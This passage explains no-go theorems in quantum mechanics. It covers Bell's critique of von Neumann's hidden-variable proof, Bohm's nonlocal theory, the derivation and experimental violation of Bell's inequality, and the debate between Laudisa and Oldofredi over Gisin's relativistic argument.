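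John Bell objected in a 1966 article that von Neumann's assumption was unreasonable. Measuring the sum of two quantities takes a different setup from measuring either one, so the three results need not add up for a single particle. Quantum mechanics requires only that their averages do. David Bohm had already published a counterexample in 1952, a theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics but in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, notes that several later proofs also relied on assumptions that Bohm's theory violates. On the how-to view, von Neumann's theorem is still useful because it identifies an assumption that any successful hidden-variable theory has to give up.

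Bell's own theorem, from 1964, has lasted better. It concerns local theories, in which a measurement in one place cannot instantly affect a result far away. In a later version, Ann measures either a or a′ on one particle, and Ben measures either b or b′ on another. Every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry fixed answers and neither person's choice affects the other's result, then

$$ab+ab'+a'b-a'b'=a(b+b')+a'(b-b')=\pm2$$

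because one bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. Over many pairs of particles, the average must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages as high as 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have confirmed that the limit fails.

Laudisa explains that local theories face the same limit even if the hidden facts determine only probabilities instead of fixed answers, provided that each person's probabilities depend only on those facts and on that person's own choice of measurement. The proof also assumes that the hidden facts are independent of those choices, and denying this would require supposing a kind of conspiracy. Bell's theorem thus has much of the power of a conservation law, because it limits a measurable quantity for every local mechanism that meets these conditions, however that mechanism works.

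Bohm's theory is consistent with Bell's theorem because it isn't local, but this makes it hard to reconcile with relativity. If Ann and Ben measure their particles far enough apart, some observers will find that Ann measured first and others that Ben did. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, defends a 2011 argument by Nicolas Gisin that uses this fact. Whoever measures first gets a result that can't depend on a choice the other hasn't made yet. A theory that gives the same results for all observers must meet this condition for both Ann and Ben, which makes it local, and Bell's theorem then rules it out. Laudisa thinks the argument assumes locality from the start. Oldofredi disagrees, but notes that some physicists are still looking for a version of Bohm's theory compatible with relativity.
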